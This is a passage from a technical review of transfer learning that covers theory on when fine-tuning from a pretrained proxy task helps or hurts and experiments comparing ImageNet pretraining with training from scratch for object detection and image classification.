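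The network can represent only linear functions, but it learns differently from a plain linear model. The slope of the loss with respect to v is proportional to w, and vice versa, so each coefficient changes at a rate proportional to w² + v². The network therefore learns features with large weights faster.

Pretraining enlarges the weights of the features that the proxy task uses. Before fine-tuning, Anguita and colleagues reset every output weight to a common value γ, much as developers replace the last layer of a real network, and give each feature's two pathways the same first-layer weight. These changes return all the coefficients to zero, so the proxy task affects fine-tuning only through the sizes of the first-layer weights.

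Suppose the proxy task gave feature x₁ a coefficient of 1 and feature x₂ a coefficient of 0. Suppose also that γ is 0 and that, before pretraining, w and v were equal and w² + v² was 0.001. Fine-tuning then starts with first-layer weights of about 1.0 for x₁ and 0.045 for x₂, so the coefficient of x₁ initially changes about 500 times as fast as that of x₂. If the target data consist of one example with inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 2, fine-tuning ends at coefficients of 1.996 and 0.004, whereas a network with equal first-layer weights would end at (1, 1). Compared with that network, pretraining reduces the squared error of the coefficients from 2 to nearly 0 if the correct coefficients are (2, 0), but raises it from 2 to about 8 if they are (0, 2).

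### The penalty that fine-tuning implicitly minimises

Anguita and colleagues prove that, among all perfect fits, fine-tuning ends at the one with the lowest total penalty. Nobody adds this penalty to the loss; it follows from the way the two layers learn. It is a sum of one cost per feature, and for γ = 0 the cost is

cost(β) = (K/4) × [1 − √(1 + r²) + r × arcsinh(r)], with r = 2β/K

K = 2c(1 + λ) × [1 + √(1 + (β_P/c)²)]

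Here β is the feature's coefficient on the target and β_P is its coefficient after pretraining. The other two numbers describe the weights before pretraining. The absolute scale, c = w² + v², measures their overall size. The relative scale, λ = (w² − v²)/c, ranges from −1, when all the weight is in the output layer, to 1, when it is all in the first layer.

The proxy task affects the penalty only through K. A feature with a large pretrained coefficient has a large K, which lowers the penalty on any given target coefficient β. When β is small compared with K, the penalty is about β²/(2K), so doubling β quadruples it. When β is much larger than K, the penalty grows almost in proportion to β.

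The shape of the penalty determines how many features the solution uses. When the penalty is quadratic, replacing a coefficient of 1 on one feature with coefficients of ½ on two equally penalized features halves the total, so solutions tend to spread over many features. When the penalty is proportional to the coefficient's size, the same split leaves the total unchanged, and solutions tend to be sparse (they use few features).

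The table gives the costs for a pretrained feature with β_P = 1 and for a new one with β_P = 0.

| Weights before pretraining | Pretrained feature, β = 1 | Pretrained feature, β = 2 | New feature, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, layers equal (c = 0.001, λ = 0) | 0.23 | 0.82 | 2.95 |
| Small, output layer dominant (c = 0.001, λ = −0.99) | 2.15 | 5.00 | 5.26 |
| Large, layers equal (c = 10, λ = 0) | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.013 |

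Only comparisons within a row matter, because multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change which fit has the lowest penalty. With small, equal layers, the penalty for a new feature is about thirteen times that for a pretrained one, but the pretrained feature's penalty is nearly quadratic. With a dominant output layer, the penalty is closer to proportional, and a new feature's penalty is only about 2.4 times a pretrained one's. With large initial weights, pretrained features have no lower penalty than new ones, so pretraining can find all the right features without making any of them easier to reuse.

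The discount and sparsity conflict because sparsity requires a penalty nearly proportional to the size of β, which occurs when β is much larger than K. K then affects the penalty only through a logarithm, so even a large difference in K gives a modest discount. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) describes this trade-off as a conservation law. Anguita and colleagues extend the law to a wide range of initial weights and prove that no setting gives both the full discount and full sparsity.

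### Four fine-tuning regimes

Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes by whether the penalty produces sparse solutions and whether it depends on pretraining. They compare them on simulated tasks with three degrees of overlap between the proxy's features and the target's.

| Regime | Penalty | Weights that produce it | Where it had the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Sum of the coefficients' absolute values | Output layer dominant before pretraining, then reset to near zero | Target shares no features with the proxy |
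| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Sum of squared coefficients, each divided by the size of its pretrained coefficient | Small weights, first layer dominant | Target uses exactly the proxy's features |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between the two penalties above | Small weights, output layer moderately dominant | Target uses a subset of the proxy's features |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Sum of squared coefficients | Large weights before pretraining, or a large γ | None of the three cases |

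If the target needs entirely new features, a bias toward the proxy's features hinders learning, while sparsity helps the network pick out the few new features that matter. If the target uses every proxy feature, the bias alone is enough to identify the right ones. If the target uses only a small subset of the proxy's features, the network needs both the bias, to stay within those features, and sparsity, to drop most of them. This last case is probably the closest to ordinary practice, where a network pretrained on a thousand kinds of object might need only the features that separate two kinds of bird.

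Anguita and colleagues calculated the errors with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't rigorous in general, and checked the results by training diagonal networks. Most of the analysis assumes that pretraining recovers the proxy's coefficients perfectly. When pretraining has too little data to do this, a more dominant output layer can help even at full overlap, because it lets fine-tuning correct features that pretraining learned badly.

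### Tests on larger networks

Anguita and colleagues then made similar adjustments to ResNet-18, a standard image network. They pretrained it on 98 of the classes in CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it on the remaining two, and repeated this for fifty random choices of classes. Fine-tuned networks did better if their early layers had started pretraining with smaller weights than usual, and worse if all the weights had started larger. Shrinking the final layer before fine-tuning helped at intermediate amounts of target data. The individual settings did not always rank as expected, but these differences were not statistically significant.

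The networks' internal activity also fitted the theory. In the last stage, it varied along fewer dimensions after fine-tuning than before, and nearly all of those dimensions were already in use after pretraining, as expected if fine-tuning selects a subset of the proxy's features. Small early layers still helped when the target was house-number digits instead of CIFAR-100 classes, and they helped slightly less with a different optimiser.

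The test on Transformers, the networks behind most language models, used arithmetic with remainders, such as finding the remainder of x + y after division by 33. Smaller initial weights in the embedding, the layer that turns inputs into vectors, generally lowered the error after fine-tuning. Tasks whose divisors shared no prime factor with those used in pretraining were noticeably harder to learn.

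These tests are good evidence that the sizes of the initial weights affect fine-tuning much later. They are weaker evidence for the match between regimes and feature overlap, because Anguita and colleagues did not control how many features the image tasks shared.

### Keeping the pretrained coefficients

Resetting the output layer keeps the features learned on the proxy task but discards the learned mapping from those features to the proxy's answers. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses fine-tuning that starts from the pretrained coefficients themselves. When the two layers are almost perfectly balanced, the main part of the penalty on a new feature with coefficient β is |β|. For a pretrained feature, it is zero if the coefficient keeps its sign and 2|β| if the sign flips. The size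 of the pretrained coefficient hardly affects the penalty.

Inherited features with the right sign are therefore free to use, while the network has to relearn those with the wrong sign. Irrelevant inherited features are also free, so nothing in the penalty pushes them out. For target data without noise, Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning recovers the correct coefficients if the number of examples is at least a constant times

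s + f + m log d

plus a small term for the desired confidence. Here d is the total number of features, s is the number that matter for the target, f is the number of irrelevant inherited features, and m is the number of relevant features that are missing or have the wrong sign.

With d = 10,000, s = 50 and no pretrained features, m is 50 and the formula gives about 510. If pretraining supplies 45 of the 50 features with the right signs, m falls to 5 and the formula gives about 96. If all 45 have the wrong signs, it gives about 510 again. If the 45 correct features come with 500 irrelevant ones, it gives about 596, which is more than without pretraining. These numbers leave out the constant, and they describe how much data is enough, so a network with less data might still succeed.

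With noisy target data, training also has to stop before the network starts fitting the noise. Declèves and colleagues prove that, given enough data, fine-tuning can find every relevant feature before it adds any new irrelevant one. But irrelevant features from pretraining may remain, and more data does not in general remove them.

### A weak shared signal and inherited noise

In the diagonal network, a proxy does harm by favoring the wrong features. In *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) prove that inherited weights can also do harm simply because they are large. They study a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every patch of an input. Each input has two patches, one containing only random noise and the other containing a signal whose sign gives the correct label. The signal is u + v₁ in the proxy task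 and u + v₂ in the target task, where u is shared and v₁ and v₂ are task-specific.

The network first trains on N₁ proxy examples. A fraction α of its filters then go into a new network, whose other filters start with random weights. The new network then trains on N₂ target examples.

During proxy training, the filters grow along u, along v₁, and along the noise in individual training examples, which they partly memorise. Only the growth along u is useful for the target. The memorised noise does damage because it overlaps by chance with the noise patch of a new target input, and each overlap adds a random amount to the output. The useful response grows in proportion to N₁ and to the squared strength of u, while the typical random response grows with the square root of N₁. More proxy data therefore helps when u is strong but adds only noise when u is close to zero.

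When both tasks have noise of the same strength σ, the bound on the target error depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

R = (α²N₁²U² + N₂²S²) / (σ⁴d(α²N₁ + N₂))

where U is the squared strength of u, S is the squared strength of the whole target signal, and d is the number of dimensions in a patch. A high R guarantees a near-optimal error. Setting α = 0 gives the ratio for training from scratch. The table shows R as a multiple of that value, for 100 target examples and half of the filters inherited.

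| Shared part of the target signal (U/S) | 1,000 proxy examples | 10,000 proxy examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 24 |

When the proxy and target tasks share no signal, training the proxy model better makes it a worse starting point. Yuan and colleagues formally prove negative transfer for a narrower set of cases. For equal noise, their proof requires S/U to be at least αN₁/N₂, and αN₁/N₂ itself to be large. It therefore applies when the proxy data greatly outnumber the target data and the shared signal is very weak.

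In a simulation with 1,000 proxy examples and 100 target examples, Yuan and colleagues varied the shared signal while keeping the total target signal constant. Inherited filters lowered accuracy when the shared signal was zero. The proof requires the number of dimensions to be at least on the order of the square of the number of examples. The simulation had only 2,000 dimensions, so the effect seems to extend beyond the conditions of the proof.

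Every reported result in the tests on photographs was a gain, so these tests provide no evidence about negative transfer. On CIFAR-100, for example, a ResNet-34 reached 68.35% accuracy when trained from scratch, 70.95% with parameters inherited from pretraining on 40 other classes, and 80.35% with parameters inherited from pretraining on 80. Adding classes increased both the number and the variety of proxy examples, so the larger gain may not come from the number alone.

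### Several pretrained models

If part of the harm comes from errors peculiar to one pretrained model, averaging over several models should reduce it. Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, work out how many models it takes in linear regression. Their method fits the target data with a penalty on the distance from each of m pretrained models. The comparison is with ridge regression, which penalises large weights and is the best possible method without transfer under their assumptions. Using the pretrained models is better if

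D + dσ²/(|d − n| − 1) < B × [m + (m − 1)(1 − ρ)]

Here D is the expected squared distance between the true weights of a proxy task and those of the target, B is the expected squared size of the target's true weights, and σ² is the noise in the proxy labels. Each pretrained model has d weights and is trained on n examples. The factor ρ is n/d if n < d and 1 otherwise.

Suppose D = B = 1, σ² = 0.5, d = 1,000 and n = 500. The left side is about 2.0. The right side is 1 for one model and 2.5 for two, so satisfying the condition takes two models. With n = 990, the left side rises to about 57, and satisfying the condition takes 57 models. Linear models are erratic when they have about as many examples as weights, because they can only just fit the noise in their labels.

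Averaging does not remove an error that all the models share. When a model is pretrained on n examples and has d weights, with n smaller than d, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. The standard choice is the set with the smallest weights, which on average equal the true weights multiplied by n/d. With n = 500 and d = 1,000, they are on average half the size they should be. Boharon and Dar correct for this by including the factor in the penalty, and prove for a simple case that the target error then approaches the lowest possible value as the number of models, m, grows. The correction also amplifies random errors, so it helps only if m is greater than 1 + d/n, which is 3 in this example.

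The condition assumes that the developer knows how each proxy task relates to the target and that the models' errors are independent. The pretrained networks developers download often share much of their training data, so real collections of models may offer less protection.

### Residual feature integration

These mechanisms suggest keeping inherited features where the target data can override them, and learning new features separately. Residual feature integration, or REFINE, does this. Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, freeze the pretrained network and train a small new network h on the target data alongside it. A final layer combines the outputs of both. In the version they analyse, the prediction is

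g(x) = u × h(x) + v · f(x)

where f(x) are the frozen features, and u and v are weights that training sets. If the frozen features are useless, training can set v to zero and h can learn the whole task. If they are useful, h has to learn only the residual, meaning whatever the frozen features leave unexplained.

Xu and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, REFINE's worst-case error shrinks as the data grows at least as fast as the error of a comparably sized network trained from scratch or of a linear model on the frozen features, whichever shrinks faster. The guarantee covers smooth target functions that differ from some linear combination of the frozen features by a limited amount. For a function of three inputs with a smoothness of 1.5, four times as much data halves the error bound for training from scratch, but cuts REFINE's bound to about a quarter if the frozen features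 explain the target almost completely.

To test REFINE with bad features, Xu and colleagues pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 with some labels randomly changed, then trained on unaltered target data.

| Method | Accuracy, 40% of proxy labels changed | Accuracy, 80% changed |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 56.1% | 56.6% |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 65.5% | 19.5% |
| LoRA (small trainable corrections to the pretrained weights) | 65.5% | 22.9% |
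| Distillation (a new network partly imitates the pretrained one) | 57.0% | 53.5% |
| REFINE | 66.2% | 56.6% |

With 40% of the labels changed, pretraining still produced useful features, and REFINE benefited from them as much as the other methods did. With 80% changed, REFINE only matched the accuracy of a network without transfer. The comparison doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, which might also have reached that accuracy.

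REFINE did not always avoid negative transfer. With CIFAR-100 as the proxy and CIFAR-10 as the target, it reached 54.4%, compared with 56.6% without transfer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns how quickly the error shrinks as data grows and allows for extra factors at any given amount of data. A developer therefore still needs to train a model from scratch for comparison.

### What the simplified models leave out

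In a diagonal network the features are the inputs, so a proxy feature is either the one the target needs or a different one. Real networks build features out of other features, and a feature inherited from pretraining can be partly right. Lippl and Lindsey found that networks with a simple nonlinearity benefit from proxy features that only correlate with the target's features, an effect the diagonal model can't represent. These models also don't cover features that pretraining never learned or has discarded.

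Anguita and colleagues' penalty also describes the solution reached if training continues until the fit is perfect, but developers usually stop much sooner. The speed of training can therefore matter even when the features are right. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) analyses a simple nonlinear model in which the proxy and the target are aligned, and finds that stronger pretraining can still cause a long delay before LoRA fine-tuning makes progress.

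The overlap is the hardest quantity to obtain in practice. Developers usually judge it from the subject matter, which can mislead them. *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026) reports experiments with networks that predict how physical systems evolve. With 16 target trajectories, a network pretrained on related physical equations had an error of 0.186, about twice the 0.094 of a network trained from scratch. With a single trajectory, the pretrained network's error was 0.365 and the other's was 0.419, a difference that was not statistically significant.

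## Experiments comparing ImageNet pretraining with training from scratch

Object detection is a good test of whether pretraining on a proxy task changes the solution a network reaches or only how soon it gets there. In the usual proxy task, ImageNet classification, a network names the object in a picture, while in detection it also has to draw a box around every object. Some detection datasets are also large enough for a network to learn the task without pretraining.

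### How ImageNet became the usual starting point

He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, point out that early neural detectors, such as those for faces, started from random weights. Pretraining detectors became a habit starting around 2014, when R-CNN and OverFeat achieved breakthrough results by fine-tuning networks already trained on ImageNet. Researchers designed most later detectors around pretrained weights, and many came to believe training a detector from scratch was difficult.

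By 2018, larger pretraining datasets were already producing only small gains. Pretraining on an Instagram dataset 3,000 times the size of ImageNet had raised detection scores by about 1.5 points.

### Mask R-CNN from random weights

Kaiming He and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, a standard detector, on COCO, which has about 118,000 training photographs with boxes around objects of 80 kinds. One version started from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights. They scored both by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high if a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, reaches a set threshold. COCO's main score averages AP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

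Batch normalisation had hampered earlier attempts to train detectors from scratch. It rescales a network's internal values using averages over the current batch of images, and these averages are erratic for detectors, whose images are so large that only two fit on each processor. Fine-tuning can avoid this problem by reusing the averages from ImageNet training, which a network with random weights doesn't have. He and colleagues therefore used group normalisation, which works within each image, both for fine-tuning and for training from scratch. They also trained for up to 540,000 steps (labelled 6×), compared with 180,000 (2×) in the usual fine-tuning schedule. They left all other settings at the values that earlier developers had chosen for fine-tuning.

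The table gives the AP for two sizes of network, ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101.

| Schedule | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-101, from scratch | ResNet-101, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 3× | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 4× | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 5× | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 6× | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

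The pretrained ResNet-50's lead shrank from 3.5 points at 2× to 0.2 points at 5× and disappeared at 6×. An experimenter who stopped at 2× would have credited pretraining with the full 3.5 points. If the ImageNet weights had led ResNet-50 to a better minimum, the lead would have remained however long both versions trained. The pretrained version was already close to its final score at 2×, so pretraining only helped it reach that score sooner, as the proxy did in the one-weight example.

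The scratch version's longer schedule is less of an unfair advantage than it may look, because the pretrained version had also trained on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures about a hundred times each. Counting repeats, the pretrained version trained on about 131 million images and the scratch version on 8.5 million. COCO images are much larger, so the pixel totals are nearly equal, at about 9.4 and 9.1 trillion.

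Two versions with equal scores can still have reached different solutions. At an overlap threshold of 0.75, the version trained from scratch scored 1.0 point higher with ResNet-50 and 0.8 higher with ResNet-101. A box of the right size fails this threshold if it is more than a seventh of its width to one side, compared with a third at a threshold of 0.5. Training from scratch also did relatively well at locating keypoints on the human body, such as joints, scoring 65.6 against 65.5 with pretraining on the ordinary 2× schedule. He and colleagues suggest that ImageNet helps less with precise positions because its labels contain no information about them.

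The result held for other networks. A ResNeXt-152, which uses about four times the computation of ResNet-101, reached 50.9 from scratch and 50.3 with pretraining. VGG-16, an older design, reached 35.2 from scratch and 35.6 with pretraining.

### Smaller target datasets

He and colleagues then repeated the comparison on parts of COCO.

| COCO training images | AP from scratch | AP with pretraining |
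|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 10,000 training images, the pretrained and scratch models reached the same final score, but the pretrained model took 60,000 steps and the scratch model took 220,000. With 3,500 images or fewer, the pretrained model scored much higher. At 1,000 images, the scratch model reached an equally low training loss, so more steps could not have closed the gap. The two models fitted the training data equally well but performed differently on new images, as happens when the target data do not determine every weight.

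For the smaller sets, He and colleagues tuned the settings for the pretrained model and used them for both models. The model trained from scratch might have done better with its own settings, so the ties are stronger evidence for training from scratch, but the gaps in the last two rows are exaggerated. At 1,000 images, they also tuned the scratch model separately, which raised its score from 3.5 to 5.4, still well below the pretrained model's 9.9.

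The number of images doesn't reliably predict when pretraining starts to matter. On PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset with about 15,000 training images, the pretrained model scored 82.7 and the model trained from scratch scored 77.6, despite training eight times as long. He and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of labelled objects. VOC has 2.3 per image and COCO has about seven, so VOC's total of about 35,000 falls between the totals for 3,500 COCO images (25,000) and 10,000 COCO images (70,000). VOC also has fewer categories than COCO, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

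### Robustness, calibration and wrong labels

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) accept that pretraining may not change ordinary accuracy but argue that it improves other properties. They pretrained image classifiers on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images.

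| Measure | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after adversarial training, ordinary pictures | 87.3% | 87.1% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy after adversarial training, attacked pictures | 45.8% | 57.4% | 24.3% | 33.5% |
| Average error over all levels of label noise | 28.7% | 15.9% | 55.4% | 39.1% |
| Calibration error | 6.4% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 3.6% |

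The first two rows concern adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture, chosen to make the network misclassify it. Adversarial training includes such pictures in the training data. Pretraining did not change accuracy on ordinary pictures, and it raised accuracy on attacked ones by 11.6 and 9.2 points. But Hendrycks and colleagues had also used attacked pictures in pretraining, and they found that pretraining without them gave no substantial robustness. The gain therefore depends on a proxy task that already includes training for robustness, and ordinary ImageNet weights would not have produced it.

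To test the effect of label noise, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR training labels with random ones, in steps of 10%. Longer training helped on COCO but does harm here, because the network eventually memorises the wrong labels. A pretrained network needs only brief fine-tuning, which can end before it memorises them. When the researchers removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from pretraining, the average error was 14.5%, slightly lower than with all the classes, so the network's useful features did not come from having already seen the same kinds of object.

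A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Pretraining at least halved the calibration error on both datasets and on Tiny ImageNet, where it fell from 8.5% to 4.2%. Pretraining also made the networks better at recognising inputs unlike anything in their training data. Given one such input and one CIFAR-100 picture, both chosen at random, the pretrained network was less confident about the unfamiliar input 83% of the time, compared with 69% for the network trained from scratch.

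These comparisons are less controlled than those on COCO. In the label-noise and calibration tests, the networks trained from scratch made 100 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1, while the pretrained ones made 10 passes at a much lower rate. Part of the benefit may come from the shorter training and lower learning rate that pretraining allows. Developers would still gain from pretraining in that case, but a network trained from scratch and stopped earlier would have been a useful comparison.

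Hendrycks and colleagues also tested datasets in which some classes were much rarer than others. In the most unequal version of CIFAR-10, pretraining cut the overall error from 23.7% to 8.0%, while the best of three methods designed for the problem reached 19.7%. This large gain in ordinary accuracy probably has the same cause as the gains on small parts of COCO, since the rarest class had only 250 examples.

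### When pretraining lowers accuracy

He and colleagues found that pretraining at worst made no difference or slightly hurt performance. Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, found that it hurt more clearly when they used stronger data augmentation. Augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as flipped, cropped, resized or recoloured ones, so the network rarely sees exactly the same image twice. They trained RetinaNet, another detector, on COCO with four levels of augmentation and continued each run until further training stopped helping.

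| Augmentation | From scratch | ImageNet pretraining | Self-training on ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 39.2 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| Plus AutoAugment (a learned mix of distortions) | 41.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| Plus large changes of scale | 43.9 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Large changes of scale with RandAugment (random distortions) | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.6 |

With the strongest augmentation, pretraining lowered the score by one point, which is negative transfer. Augmentation works somewhat like extra target data, so it should reduce the benefit of pretraining. That explains why the gain shrank, but not why pretraining became harmful. Because the models trained to convergence, the pretrained starting weights must have led to a slightly worse solution under these settings.

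Zoph and colleagues suspect that ImageNet training discards information about position, which detection needs, and that fine-tuning does not fully restore it, but they did not test this directly. The training settings may also explain the result. Zoph and colleagues report the same learning rate of 0.32 for these runs, and a pretrained network might have done better with a lower one. That would bias the test against pretraining, whereas the search for settings on the smaller COCO sets had favoured pretraining.

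Self-training, in the last column, uses the same ImageNet pictures. A detector trained on COCO draws boxes on them, and a new detector then trains on the COCO labels and these machine-made boxes together. This raised AP at every level of augmentation, so the pictures themselves were useful. The harm from pretraining came from the classification task, from doing it before detection instead of alongside it, or from both.

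Another experiment used a fifth of COCO and trained on ImageNet classification and detection at the same time, starting from random weights. This joint training reached 33.6, compared with 33.3 for pretraining, 34.1 for self-training and 30.7 for training on COCO alone. It needed only 19 passes through ImageNet, while the pretrained weights took 350. But every use of ImageNet helped with so little target data, so the experiment doesn't show whether joint training would have avoided the drop in accuracy on the full dataset.

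Pretraining without labels did no better than ordinary ImageNet pretraining. Zoph and colleagues tried SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. A ResNet-50 scored 41.1 when trained from scratch and 40.4 when it started from either SimCLR or ordinary ImageNet weights.

ImageNet pretraining added 2.6 points when the model was then trained on a fifth of COCO, about 24,000 images. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, in which pretraining and training from scratch tied at 10,000 images. The two experiments used different detectors, networks and augmentation, so there is probably no fixed number of images at which pretraining stops helping. Pretraining was essential on a much smaller dataset, a version of PASCAL VOC with 1,500 images, where the task is to label every pixel. Zoph and colleagues scored 41.5%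 there without pretraining and more than 85% with good pretrained weights. Even on COCO, fine-tuning a pretrained model was 1.3 to 8 times faster than training from scratch.

### Higher proxy accuracy and target accuracy

Zoph and colleagues also found that when they trained detectors on a fifth of COCO, starting from better ImageNet weights gave better results. Weights with 84.5% ImageNet accuracy led to 33.3 AP, while weights with 86.9% accuracy, from a method that used 300 million extra unlabelled images, led to 35.9 AP. On the full dataset, both did worse than random weights. Improving a proxy model therefore helps with some targets but not others.

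Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, examined this relationship in more than 4,800 trained networks. The proxy task was classifying images from either JFT, Google's collection of 303 million labelled images, or a version of ImageNet with 14 million images. They tested each network on more than 20 target tasks, mostly by freezing its weights and training a simple classifier on its features with 1 to 25 examples per class.

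Target accuracy rose with proxy accuracy but usually levelled off well below 100%. Abnar and colleagues fitted the best networks with the formula

target error = k × (proxy error)^α + e

where k, α and e depend on the two tasks and the number of target examples. The last term, e, is the error that would remain if the network made no mistakes on the proxy. Suppose k = 1, α = 2 and e = 0.2. Halving the proxy error from 40% to 20% lowers the target error from 36% to 24%, but removing the remaining 20% of proxy error lowers it by only 4 points more.

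The remaining error isn't just a sign that the target labels are ambiguous. It changed with the choice of proxy dataset and with the number of target examples, while the ambiguity of the target stayed the same. Accuracy levelled off earliest for tasks unlike the proxy, such as classifying microscope images of bowel tissue or aerial photographs of land use. For these tasks, features from a middle layer of the network worked as well as those from the top layer or better. (A later section discusses which ImageNet features survive fine-tuning.)

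A change that lowers proxy accuracy can raise target accuracy. Abnar and colleagues increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in only the final layer during pretraining. Beyond a certain strength, this lowered accuracy on the proxy but raised it on some targets. They attribute this to information moving from the final layer, which developers replace before training on the target, to the layers below. The best strength differed between targets, so no single checkpoint was best for all.

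Proxy accuracy was still a good predictor overall, and network size, the amount of proxy data and pretraining length added little to the prediction once proxy accuracy was known. The study included no networks trained from scratch on the target datasets, and it focused on very small target datasets, where Abnar and colleagues expected pretraining to help most. It therefore provides evidence about the limits of improving a proxy, but little about whether to use one.

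### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Developers still train some detectors from random weights. *Numbat* (2026), which describes a new machine-learning software framework, includes a detector trained on COCO without pretrained weights. The detector belongs to the YOLO family, which is popular for fast detection, and its training schedule follows an existing recipe for training from scratch. Such recipes usually require about 600 passes through COCO, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

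Their own YOLO26 models start with 150 passes through Objects365, a larger detection dataset, before fine-tuning on COCO. Unlike ImageNet classification, this pretraining uses the same task as the target. Matching the task doesn't guarantee a benefit. Zoph and colleagues cite an earlier finding that pretraining on Open Images, which also has bounding boxes, lowered COCO scores.

Many other recent detectors start from self-supervised networks trained on very large image collections. The best known of these networks are Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) built a real-time detector on DINOv2. Its largest version reached 60.1 AP on COCO, the first real-time result above 60. A medium-sized version scored 54.3 AP with DINOv2 and 52.3 with CAEv2, the pretrained network in the detector they started from. Additional pretraining on Objects365 added 0.7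 points. They also lowered the learning rate, partly to preserve what DINOv2 had learned.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a detector built on DINOv3 that reached 57.8 AP after 50 passes through COCO, as reported in *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3*. The largest YOLO models in their comparison reached between 53.3 and 55.7 AP after 300 to 600 passes. The saving is smaller than these counts suggest, because they exclude DINOv3's own training. Their small model improved on its predecessor by 4.6 points on large objects but only 1.0 on small ones, a difference they attribute to DINOv3's limited ability to capture fine detail. The older finding about ImageNet pretraining and precise positions may have a similar explanation.

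The choice of proxy now seems to matter more than it did in 2020. *CODI* (2026) compares several pretraining methods for a small vision Transformer on COCO:

| Pretraining method | AP on COCO |
|---|---|
| Supervised (with labels) | 46.2 |
| DINO | 48.4 |
| iBOT | 49.4 |
| DINOv2 | 49.9 |
| CODI | 50.4 |

The first three rows use the same network, and self-supervised pretraining is ahead by 2.2 to 3.2 points. The last two rows use slightly smaller image patches. In the earlier SimCLR experiment, supervised and self-supervised pretraining scored the same.

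Pretrained networks also perform well without being fine-tuned on the target task. *DINOv3* (2025) reports state-of-the-art detection on COCO with the main network frozen and only the detection layers on top trained on bounding boxes. Its lead over other systems was larger on COCO-O, which tests the same kinds of object in unusual styles, such as sketches. This fits the earlier evidence that pretraining improves robustness more than standard accuracy.

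These results show that good detectors can start from self-supervised weights, but they don't overturn the 2018 finding. The experiments compare one pretrained network with another, or whole systems that also differ in design and augmentation. They don't include the same detector trained from random weights, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from pretraining.

Views of how much data is enough have also changed. He and colleagues considered COCO, where pretraining and training from scratch tied, large enough to train on directly, while *DINOv3* describes the same set of 118,000 images as small. Robinson and colleagues argue that developers have tuned fast detectors too closely to COCO. On 100 varied datasets, their medium model averaged 61.7 AP, compared with 57.0 for the medium YOLO11, and larger YOLO models did no better. Design differences may explain part of this gap.

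For specialised uses, COCO has itself become a proxy. For example, the detectors in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), which find fruit on trees, start from YOLO26 weights trained on COCO.

### Camera traps: a general proxy and a similar one

Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, tested whether pretraining on pictures of African wildlife prepares a model to recognise African wildlife better than pretraining on ImageNet does. The target task was to identify 17 kinds of animal in pictures from automatic cameras in Kenya, with 700 training images of each. The more similar proxy used 700 images of each of 16 species from Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of camera-trap pictures from Tanzania.

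ImageNet pretraining raised accuracy on both easy and difficult images. Pretraining on Serengeti pictures gave only a small gain over random weights. Using ImageNet first and Serengeti second was no more accurate than using ImageNet alone, but it shortened the final stage of training. (A later section covers similar comparisons in scientific fields.)

Hockerts and colleagues attribute the result to the size and variety of ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes. The Serengeti set had about 11,000 pictures, roughly as many as the target set. The experiment therefore compares a large, general proxy with a small one that resembles the target, and a Serengeti set of a million pictures might have worked better than ImageNet. To isolate the effect of similarity to the target, the experimenters would have needed to pretrain on an equally small sample of ImageNet.

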